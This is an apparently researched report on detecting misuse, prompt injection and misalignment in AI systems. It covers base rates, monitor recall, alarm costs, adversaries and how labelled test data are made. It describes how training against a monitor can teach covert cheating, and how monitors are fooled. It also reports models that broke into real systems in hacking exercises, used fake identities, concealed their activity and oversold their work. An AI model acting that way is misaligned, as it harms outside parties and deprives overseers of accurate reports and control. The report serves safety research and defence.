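On average the detector catches 900 cases of misuse, 90 injections and 0.9 cases of misalignment. It also flags about 999 harmless sessions, so about half of its roughly 1,990 alarms are real. People may still not take the alarms seriously. Axelsson cited research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

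The chance that a given alarm is the misaligned session is 0.9/1,990, or about 0.05%. An analyst who has read a few hundred alarms will have seen plenty of misuse, some injections and almost certainly no misalignment. They will probably start to assume that every strange session is misuse or an injection.

Suppose an update makes the detector miss all misalignment. It still catches 990 of the 1,101 harmful sessions, so its overall recall falls only from 90.0% to 89.9%, and nobody looking at that number would notice. If the same update also raised recall on misuse from 90% to 91%, overall recall would rise to 90.9%, and the company would probably consider the update an improvement.

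A company that reports only a pooled score can therefore lose its protection against the rarest threat without knowing it. Reporting recall for each threat would reveal the loss only if the company had enough examples of misalignment to test on, because recall measured on one real case can only be 0% or 100%.

Using a separate detector for each threat would make the difference in rarity explicit. The table shows how each detector would perform if both had the same recall and false positive rate, and how low each one's false positive rate would have to be for half its alarms to be real.

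| Threat | Sessions per million | Precision with 0.1% false positives | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 47% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Injection | 100 | 8% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Misalignment | 1 | 0.09% | 1 in 1.1 million |

Splitting the detector into three would raise the number of false alarms from about 1,000 to almost 3,000 if the three rarely made the same mistake. But the company could set each detector's threshold separately, and it would see at once if one stopped working.

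A false positive rate of 0.1% per tool call produces far more false alarms than the same rate per session. If a harmless session contains 100 tool calls and the errors are independent, the detector raises at least one false alarm in about 10% of such sessions.

### What people have measured

The rates in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Two recent studies looked for injections in public text. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the web for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that an agent receives but a person viewing the page can't see, then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand.

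In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with pages that a real browser agent had read. They selected pages that a classifier had flagged, plus a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases, and had three language models vote on whether each page contained an injection.

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans for misuse. The largest count for misalignment comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, described in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

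| Source | What it counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages with instructions aimed at AI systems | 1.2 billion web addresses |
| Nakibly and Babo | 43 hidden attacks | 142.7 million GitHub items |
| Chen and colleagues | 58,036 pages with an injection | 1.09 million pages already under suspicion |
| Anthropic | 11.4 million banned accounts, January to June 2026 | total accounts not given |
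| IT Brief UK | about 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the top level | tens of millions of internal coding sessions |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the threats. The web study found injections on about eight pages per million, but many were defensive, such as instructions telling scrapers not to reuse personal information. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the full dataset, which includes two other sources, were attempts to steal data. The web study also relied on a phrase search, which misses attacks worded differently. The GitHub study found one attack in 3.3 million items, but it counted only hidden text, so its total excludes attacks in plain view.

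In the *BrowseSafe++* study, 5.3% of suspicious pages turned out to contain an injection. This figure is closer to a measure of precision and is not a base rate.

By these figures, if an agent read 100 random web pages per session, it would encounter an injection in about 0.08% of sessions, eight times the rate in the invented example. But agents don't choose pages at random, and most of these injections would do little harm even if they worked.

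The GitHub study also shows the base-rate problem in practice. After two rounds of classification by language models and a check for text copied from standard forms, 1,019 items were still labeled "attack". Manual review confirmed 32 of them, or 3%. Another 101 were notes that projects had left for their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The models had put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. Nakibly and Babo had also tried a phrase search on a month of GitHub data, and 116 of its 123 remaining candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection.

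Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that caught about 98% of injections in their benchmark's HTML web pages and flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so nearly 99% of its alarms were correct. If injections were as rare as on the public web, at eight pages per million, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be correct. GPT-6 Astra flagged about 14% of the harmless pages, so at the same rate fewer than one in 18,000 of its alarms would be correct. The harmless test pages may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, so real performance could be better, but it would have to be far better before people could feasibly review the alarms.

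Base rates also vary between targets and over time. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 19 targeted projects belonging to six large companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A maintainer of one of those projects faces a much higher rate than one in 3.3 million. Google scanned monthly archives of two to three billion web pages and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it didn't publish the counts. A threshold with acceptable precision for one customer or month may not have it for another.

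The misuse figures depend heavily on what counts as misuse. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans may include accounts banned for breaking its rules on where people can use its products, and the company overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period. By contrast, ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge* (2026) reports that an Anthropic analysis of malicious hacking covered 832 banned accounts over a year. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users had asked for help with biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. These figures come without session counts, so a designer can't use them to calculate a rate for the formula.

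OpenAI's count comes with a rough total of "tens of millions" of sessions. If that means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, even counting the staff tests, and an alert isn't a confirmed case of misalignment. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, by contrast, ten runs, or 8% of the total, included out-of-scope actions. These rates differ so much that a single base rate for misalignment means little without a description of what the agent was doing and whether overeager actions count.

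### What zero detections prove

To see how much OpenAI's lack of top-level alarms proves, suppose each session has the same small probability q of triggering one, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no alarms in N sessions is

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN).

This chance falls to 5% when qN is about 3, so after N sessions without an alarm, the 95% upper bound on q is about 3/N. For 20 million sessions, that is about one in 6.7 million.

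That bound applies to the rate of alarms. The rate of scheming could be much higher. If π is the share of sessions that contain scheming and r is the monitor's recall, the monitor detects scheming in a share πr of all sessions. The result shows that πr is below 3/N, so π is below 3/(rN). With 90% recall, the bound allows about three scheming sessions among the 20 million. With 1% recall it allows 300, and with zero recall it allows any number, because the monitor would never detect scheming however often it occurred.

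Everything therefore depends on recall, which OpenAI can't confidently measure on real traffic. Some evidence is encouraging. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that people might have missed. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But employees can only report what they notice, and a competent schemer would try to go unnoticed. OpenAI also said the sabotage test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

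There were no top-level alarms, false ones included, so the false positive rate is also probably below about one in 6.7 million. That is well below the one in 1.1 million that the misalignment detector in the invented example would need. But a developer can achieve a rate that low just by setting a very strict threshold, and without knowing recall, nobody can say how much scheming the detector misses.

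The assumption that sessions are independent is also doubtful for misalignment. Twenty million sessions with different users give many chances to meet a malicious user, but they may involve only a handful of models. If one of those models would misbehave only in a situation that never arose during the five months, the sessions provide almost no evidence about what it would do there. When the company introduces a new model, the old count is weak evidence about how it will behave. The figure also leaves out sessions the monitor didn't cover, which OpenAI put at less than 0.1% of traffic. That could still be thousands of sessions, mostly in custom or local set-ups.

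### Why the costs matter as much as the rates

So far, a precision of 0.05% has sounded useless, but whether it is depends on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is harmful. Acting on a harmless session costs C_false, and ignoring a harmful one costs C_miss. Assuming that acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which is the same as p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

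A chat service may be able to block a request when it suspects misuse. If helping a malicious user is nine times as bad as refusing an honest one, the service should block only when p is above 10%. Refusing honest users does harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would obstruct health researchers.

Deciding whether to investigate a possibly deceptive model is different. A false alarm takes perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time, and the user may never know about it. A miss could be extremely harmful, because the same model is running in all the other sessions. If the developer considers a miss 100,000 times as bad as a wasted half-hour, it should investigate whenever p is above 0.001%. The 0.05% chance in the million-session example is 50 times that. Reading all 1,990 alarms would take one person about 1,000 hours,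 or six months of work, but many developers would consider that worthwhile for a 90% chance of finding the misaligned session.

But if the company automatically suspended the user's account after every alarm, it would suspend about 1,090 people who had done nothing wrong, including 90 victims of prompt injection. Lowering the threshold to improve the chance of finding the misaligned model would increase the number of wrongful suspensions, to about 10,000 at a false positive rate of 1%.

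Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of prompt injection attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker can keep looking for one that works, and a single success is enough to leak private data. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. This favours a low alarm threshold, which also means more false alarms. These are tolerable if an alarm only warns the agent about a web page, but much less so if every alarm stops the agent's work.

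Even a single threat often needs more than one threshold. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two responses to suspected violations by users. The milder one delays the answer while further checks run, then shows it if they pass. The other blocks the user's access to the model and requires high confidence. A developer could treat suspected misalignment similarly, with a low threshold for reading a session and a much higher one for withdrawing a model that thousands of customers depend on.

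For conventional intrusion detection, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting time instead. Waiting is reasonable when an employee's account has behaved slightly oddly, since more evidence will arrive, but it is a poor policy when an agent is about to send the customer database to a stranger.

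Because misalignment is so rare, a given score indicates a lower probability of misalignment than of misuse, which calls for a higher threshold. But missing a case of misalignment may do so much harm, and investigating takes so little effort, that a much smaller probability is enough to justify an investigation, which calls for a lower threshold. These effects could cancel out and give misuse and misalignment the same best threshold, but only by coincidence, and any change in the base rate or the response would make the best thresholds differ again.

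## What each adversary knows and controls

Error rates measured on past sessions hold only while the people and models behind the threats keep behaving the same way. An attacker who learns what triggers a detector can change the next attempt to avoid it. How easily an adversary can do this differs between someone who plants injections, a user who intends misuse, and a misaligned model, which may not be trying to avoid detection.

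| | Injector | Misuser | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write or change | A web page, file or message that an agent may read | The user's side of the conversation, and the number of accounts | Its own reasoning and actions, and any files it leaves for later sessions |
| Knows of the detector | Published descriptions, plus whatever practice on the same product reveals | The same, plus every refusal | Descriptions in its training data, and any monitoring code it comes across at work |
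| Can try | Whenever an agent happens to read the document | As often as accounts and money allow | In every session of every copy |
| Gets as feedback | A visible success or, usually, silence | An immediate answer, refusal or ban | Blocks during a session, and rewards during training |
| Adapts | By rewriting the document | By rewriting the request or opening a new account | Within a session, or through further training |

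The injector gets the least feedback. Someone who hides instructions in a hotel's web page can't choose which agents read it or what their users have asked for. An injector trying to steal email knows the attack worked if the email arrives, but if nothing arrives, can't tell whether no agent read the page, an agent ignored the instructions, or a screen caught them. A misuser sees each refusal immediately and can rephrase the request, but repeated refusals on one account are evidence of misuse, at least until the misuser opens another account.

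A misaligned model controls more of the evidence than either outsider, because it writes the reasoning and takes the actions that the monitor reads. But a copy of the model usually doesn't remember its other sessions, so it loses what it learned from a block when the session ends. When Anthropic replayed its incidents with auto mode on, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block, and the classifier blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. Anthropic ran too few replays to say how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through, but Anthropic saw it make only simple changes of approach.

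Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which a web page can't do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's July incident in simulation for several models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of results because it was too aware of the simulation. Opus 5.5 didn't attack anyone in those experiments, but they think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that this might be an alignment test. If so, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

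### How much one session can show

A reviewer can often find an injection by reading a single document, before any agent has read it. The document contains the full instruction, such as one to forward the user's inbox.

Misuse can also be obvious from one request, but a misuser can spread the work over several accounts so that each session looks harmless. Standard monitors score one session at a time, and making those scores more accurate won't fully solve the problem. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a real hacking operation against thirty targets, which Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions.

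Their monitor does this on live traffic. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then turns the session into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares the embedding e with the centres c₁, c₂, … of existing clusters of similar sessions, which may come from any user. The session joins the cluster with the highest value of e·cⱼ, or starts a new one if no centre is close enough.

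When the highest suspicion scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those sessions together and decides whether to refuse the current request. For example, five sessions that each score 0.4 would individually pass a monitor with a threshold of 0.8, but their total of 2.0 might trigger a review.

Brown and colleagues mixed simulated hacking campaigns into ordinary agent traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

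| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor with memory also caught campaigns about 30% earlier and added negligible delay to about 99% of requests. This is a worthwhile improvement but not a solution, because refusing 1.47% of the 27,200 harmless conversations means refusing about 400 of them, and there were only 272 harmful ones. Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic, which would make precision worse, and Brown and colleagues found that memory's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

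Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found one weakness that delayed review of related sessions and another that caused false alarms because the monitor kept ambiguous examples in memory for too long. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both. Testing a defence only on fixed attacks tends to overstate its strength.

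The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, which need only one session, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even when they switched accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within a single conversation helped only up to a point.

Misalignment may require even more sessions to detect. Suppose that the tests an honest model writes miss an important fault in 10% of sessions, and that a model which underperforms on purpose misses one in 12%. A single missed fault is almost no evidence, since it multiplies the odds of deliberate underperformance by only 0.12/0.10 = 1.2. Over n sessions, the expected excess of missed faults, measured in standard deviations of chance variation, is

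z = 0.02√n / √(0.1 × 0.9).

After 100 sessions z is 0.7, which could easily be luck. After 10,000 it is 6.7, which luck can't plausibly explain, although harder work or different customers still could. A developer who ranked sessions by how suspicious each one looked would miss this excess, because no individual session stands out.

A detector with memory therefore has to group sessions differently for each threat. It has to group sessions that read the same document to catch an injection, sessions run by the same people to catch misuse, and sessions that ran on the same model, whoever the users were, to catch misalignment. The clusters that Brown and colleagues used would be little help with the poor tests, because nothing in any of those tests would raise the standard monitor's score.

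Copies of a model can also leave traces for one another. AISI reports that in the July incident, the agent that offered to collaborate with others also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. Someone who read only a later session would see an agent using an account it hadn't created, but would need the earlier session to understand why.

### Whether misaligned models hide what they do

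The four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment don't fit the assumption, often made by designers of misalignment monitors, that the model conceals its behaviour. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left internet access open.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

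Anthropic studied the first three cases in depth and identified two faults. The model was willing to cause harm to finish a task (recklessness), and it explained away evidence that it was on the real internet (biased reasoning). Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence.

If misaligned models generally behave like this, they are easier to catch than a careful thief. But a model can mislead a monitor without hiding anything, as Mythos 5 did when its talk of a simulation persuaded Anthropic's monitor. To see how biased the model's reasoning was, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the systems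 were real.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would supposedly not read. This hints that the model held something back from people, but the effect is modest, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model said.

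Järviniemi and colleagues found an even larger gap between what the model said and what it did. They took the UK transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked about the attack after about four such edits, the model answered more often than not that it would do harm and was out of scope. But when the model resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

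Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged the harm when asked. For three of the six, the gap between their answers and their actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. So a monitor that questions an agent can get an accurate answer that doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

The July incident is also the main counterexample to the finding of no concealment. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according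 to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). However, the agent was deceiving outsiders, and UK AISI could still read its plans in its transcripts.

These cases are a poor basis for generalising because people can study only the incidents they discover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes finding three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It might also have missed a model that had hidden its actions well. If four further incidents had involved concealment and the search had a 5% chance of finding each one, it would have missed all four 81% of the time.

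Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The first scan didn't depend on the model's explanations, so a misleading chain of thought alone wouldn't have evaded it. But the scan would have missed sabotage that didn't involve internet access, and the final reviewer was itself a Claude model.

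Other evidence suggests that current models are poor at hiding. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs. Rein, who works with the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked from inside Anthropic for weaknesses that a model could exploit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the models as "comically bad" at some parts of operating unnoticed.

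In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The incidents therefore show that a model can do serious damage without hiding, but they provide little evidence about how many models hide successfully.

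### What the defender can do about each

Banning an account is quick and affects one customer, but the person behind it may come back under another name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a broader response to operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

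Removing a malicious document protects every agent that would have read it. The AI developer can block the document for its own agents, but removing it usually requires help from whoever hosts it. After the July incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub to take down what the agent had left behind. The agent had planted instructions for other AI systems to follow, so part of the response to its misbehavior was the same as the response to a prompt injection.

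UK AISI also switched off internal access to its most capable models. When the model is at fault, this is the equivalent of a ban, and it affects everyone who uses the model. Suspending only the user whose session exposed the problem would not help, because the same model would still be running for everyone else.

Retraining can keep a model in use, but it is slow and the results are uncertain. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks, partly because its employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

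In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more of this kind of training. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for newer models, but still 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

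### Training a model against its monitor

If a developer with a good monitor uses it in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model can earn more reward either by behaving better or by avoiding alarms without behaving better.

Suppose honest work solves a difficult coding task 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, while cheating always earns 1. The developer subtracts 1 for each alarm. The monitor catches cheating 90% of the time when the model's reasoning mentions it openly, but only 10% of the time when it doesn't. Open cheating then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training reinforces whatever earns most, so it pushes the model towards hidden cheating. Honest work would earn more than hidden cheating only if the penalty for each alarm were larger than 6.

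The developer would also overestimate how much cheating had fallen if they judged by the number of alarms. Suppose the model originally cheats on 100 tasks, openly on 80 and covertly on 20, which produces 74 alarms on average. If training turns half of the open cheating into honest work and the other half into covert cheating, the model still cheats on 60 tasks, 40% fewer than before, but sets off only six alarms on average, a drop of 92%.

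Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose the chain of thought as evidence by training on it directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that changes to the rewards in reinforcement learning could also make the reasoning less readable. A developer can expose the chain of thought to training pressure by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model includes a section on "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is a target.

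Outsiders also learn from being caught, but the developer doesn't train them. A misuser gets one refusal at a time and has to work out the reason. Training gives a model an enormous number of graded attempts and adjusts it based on the grades. Training also changes the source of the detector's evidence, because the network being trained produces the behaviour, the reasoning and the activations. Training a model to ignore malicious web pages doesn't change the pages, so a detector can still read them as before.

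A developer can use alarms without feeding them into the reward. While monitoring training, Anthropic found flawed tasks that the model could finish only by misbehaving, such as by guessing passwords, and repaired or removed many of them. But choosing which model to release can still favor models that evade the monitor. If a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose misbehavior the monitor is most likely to miss.

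A measurement is more useful if it played no part in training or in choosing between versions. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely across training runs before it investigated the incidents. The decline it then found in its newer models is more believable because nobody had been training them to score well on that measure.

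## Where the labelled examples come from

To find out whether a detector works, a developer has to run it on cases that are already labelled, for example as "harmful" or "harmless". Mistakes in the labels cause errors in every figure that depends on them.

Suppose a test set contains 100 sessions labelled "misaligned", but in 30 of them the model had only misread its task. A perfect detector flags only the other 70, so its measured recall is 70%. A cruder detector that flags any odd session catches all 100, so a developer who trusted the labels would measure its recall as 100% and choose it over the perfect one.

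Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) encountered a mild version of this problem in *DriftNet*. Their detector looks for prompt injections in the log of an agent's tool calls. It missed 12 attacks in its final test. They read those logs and found that nine had no legible instruction where the label placed the injection. They attribute most of the misses to flaws in the generated data.

### Planting an instruction

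Injection is the easiest of the three threats to label because the researcher writes the planted instruction and so knows where it is and what it tells the agent to do. If the instruction is to send money to a certain account, the simulated bank's records show whether the agent obeyed. Kale and Vishwanath produced about 23,000 runs this way for each of six models, and the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of the runs that used the main attack format.

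In the data behind DriftNet, each of the 71,024 steps is labelled as harmless, the point where an injection arrives, an action that serves the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. Using these labels, Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that their detector identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of the attacked sessions and flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted. But a single generator produced all the data, and the people and organisations in its simulated worlds follow a pattern. A simple lookup that uses this pattern can sort 86% of the sessions correctly without detecting any injection.

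Someone still has to define the threat. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something its user didn't request, so a note instructing colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop doesn't count. But probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 90% of such notes in familiar applications.

### A near-perfect score on gibberish

Correct labels can also mislead, because a detector may separate the two groups by something other than the threat. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), the threat was a banner with a malicious instruction, pasted over a screenshot of a web page. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots, while the model replayed recorded web tasks. On 20 tasks kept for testing, the probe separated steps with a banner from clean ones with an AUROC (which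 the paper calls AUC) of 0.998.

They then changed only the banner's content, keeping its position, size, font and colour the same. The table shows how well the same probe separated each banner from clean screenshots, and how well it separated the real attack from each substitute.

| Banner | Against clean screenshots | Real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
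| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.49 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.72 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The probe reacted to gibberish as strongly as to the attack. It seems to have learned mostly to detect that a certain kind of text block had appeared on the page. It may also have learned something about the text's meaning, since the real attack scored higher than the harmless instruction in 90% of the pairs, but Li and colleagues tried only five harmless instructions. The 0.49 is also imprecise because it comes from 20 test tasks, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65.

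Before the experiment, Li and colleagues had planned a check with a different harmless banner. The probe hardly reacted to that one (0.54), but this doesn't establish that it detects malice, because the banner also differed from the attack in colour, length and style, any of which could explain the result.

The probe scored only 0.71 on attacks hidden in the page's code and 0.77 on attacks hidden in a tool's output. A classifier that used four numbers and no activations scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. By construction, this is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack, so it is enough on its own to separate them.

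Li and colleagues propose that anyone who reports such a score should report how well a few simple numbers do on the same data. If they match the probe, its score isn't evidence that it detects malicious content. For visible attacks, researchers should build substitutes like those in the table and compare the attack with them directly. They should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because the steps within a task resemble one another. A probe that fails these checks can support at most the narrower claim that it "distinguishes clean from this attack surface on this split".

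Li and colleagues call the protocol a candidate. They tested it on one model and one benchmark, and they designed the main checks after seeing the 0.998 result. Later work by Kale and Vishwanath on six text agents supports the general point, but it also shows that each remedy is specific, so a researcher has to suspect a shortcut before building the example that removes it. When Kale and Vishwanath added only injection-free versions of the attacked moments to the training data, the probe still flagged 89% of harmless notices formatted like attacks.

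Because an injection is a piece of text, a researcher can delete or replace it without changing the rest of the session. It is much harder to remove a user's motive or a model's aim while keeping everything else the same.

### Writing a policy

A misuse label depends on a written policy and on somebody's judgement of how it applies. Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same help can serve harmful or legitimate purposes. A program that tries a list of stolen passwords on a login page is useful to a thief, and also to a security team that wants to know which customers to warn. Two companies could reasonably label a request for this program differently, and a company that revises its policy has to relabel old sessions even though their content is the same.

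Reviewers can also agree about most sessions and still disagree about which ones are misuse. Suppose two people review 1,000 sessions and each marks 50 as misuse, but only 25 sessions appear on both lists. They agree on 95% of the sessions, but almost all of those are obviously harmless. They agree on only a third of the 75 sessions that at least one of them marked.

Synthetic conversations avoid some of this because the writer can decide what the user intends, but an invented criminal may explain the plan more openly than a real one would. Sessions from banned accounts are more realistic, but they contain mainly the misuse that existing detectors and reviewers caught, so a new detector trained on them may miss the same kinds of misuse. Developers do have many examples, though they can disagree about how to label them.

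### Knowing what a model was aiming at

To label a session as misaligned, a reviewer may need to know why the model acted as it did. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then told its user that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning shows that it knew about the deletion, but not whether it wanted to mislead the user or just wrote the kind of cheerful summary that usually ends a task.

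Zhang found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% of the sessions, and of evading monitoring in around another 2%. That gives roughly 170 natural examples of each, which is useful. But people could recognise these cases from the record, so we can't use them to tell how well a detector would do against a model that left less evidence.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that this labelling problem is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, but labelling one deceptive means making a claim about what the model believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues found that researchers can seldom determine either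 from the examples in use.

They borrow a comparison from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Only a poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently against an opponent who could see the cards. To find out which of these a model resembles, a researcher has to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

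It is harder to tell what a language model believes than what an animal believes. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's aims are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. Its beliefs also shift easily with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and labelling it a lie would be wrong.

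The obvious way to label lies is to look for contradictions. In a study on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a conflicting answer as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these candidates with full information about each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Substitutes for natural misalignment

Because confirmed natural cases are scarce, researchers make their own. The quickest way is to tell a model to misbehave, as in the simulated sabotage tasks that give an agent a hidden side task. The researcher knows exactly what the agent was supposed to do, and the rest of its work can be realistic. But the agent is obeying an order, so a detector may learn to recognise the order, or the style of an agent working on two things at once.

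A model may also treat the order as role-play. One test in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it surrounded the lie with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector trained on such examples might learn to detect fiction instead of lying.

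Researchers can instead train the misbehaviour into a model, which is then called a model organism. The quirky and backdoored models described earlier are examples, as are models with a hidden goal. These models can misbehave without being instructed to in the prompt, and researchers can compare them with their original versions. However, a model that misbehaves whenever a trigger appears may have acquired a reflex like the opossum's. The extra training may also change the model's activations in ways unrelated to misalignment, and a detector could learn those changes.

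Researchers have tried to make organisms actually hold false beliefs by training them on documents about a world in which those beliefs are true. Smith and colleagues report that this works only some of the time, and less often when the belief is implausible. Someone still has to check what the model believes, which was the original problem. An organism that also learns to hide its belief is a more realistic test, but its maker has less evidence that it holds the belief. The organisms whose lies researchers can verify are therefore probably easier to catch.

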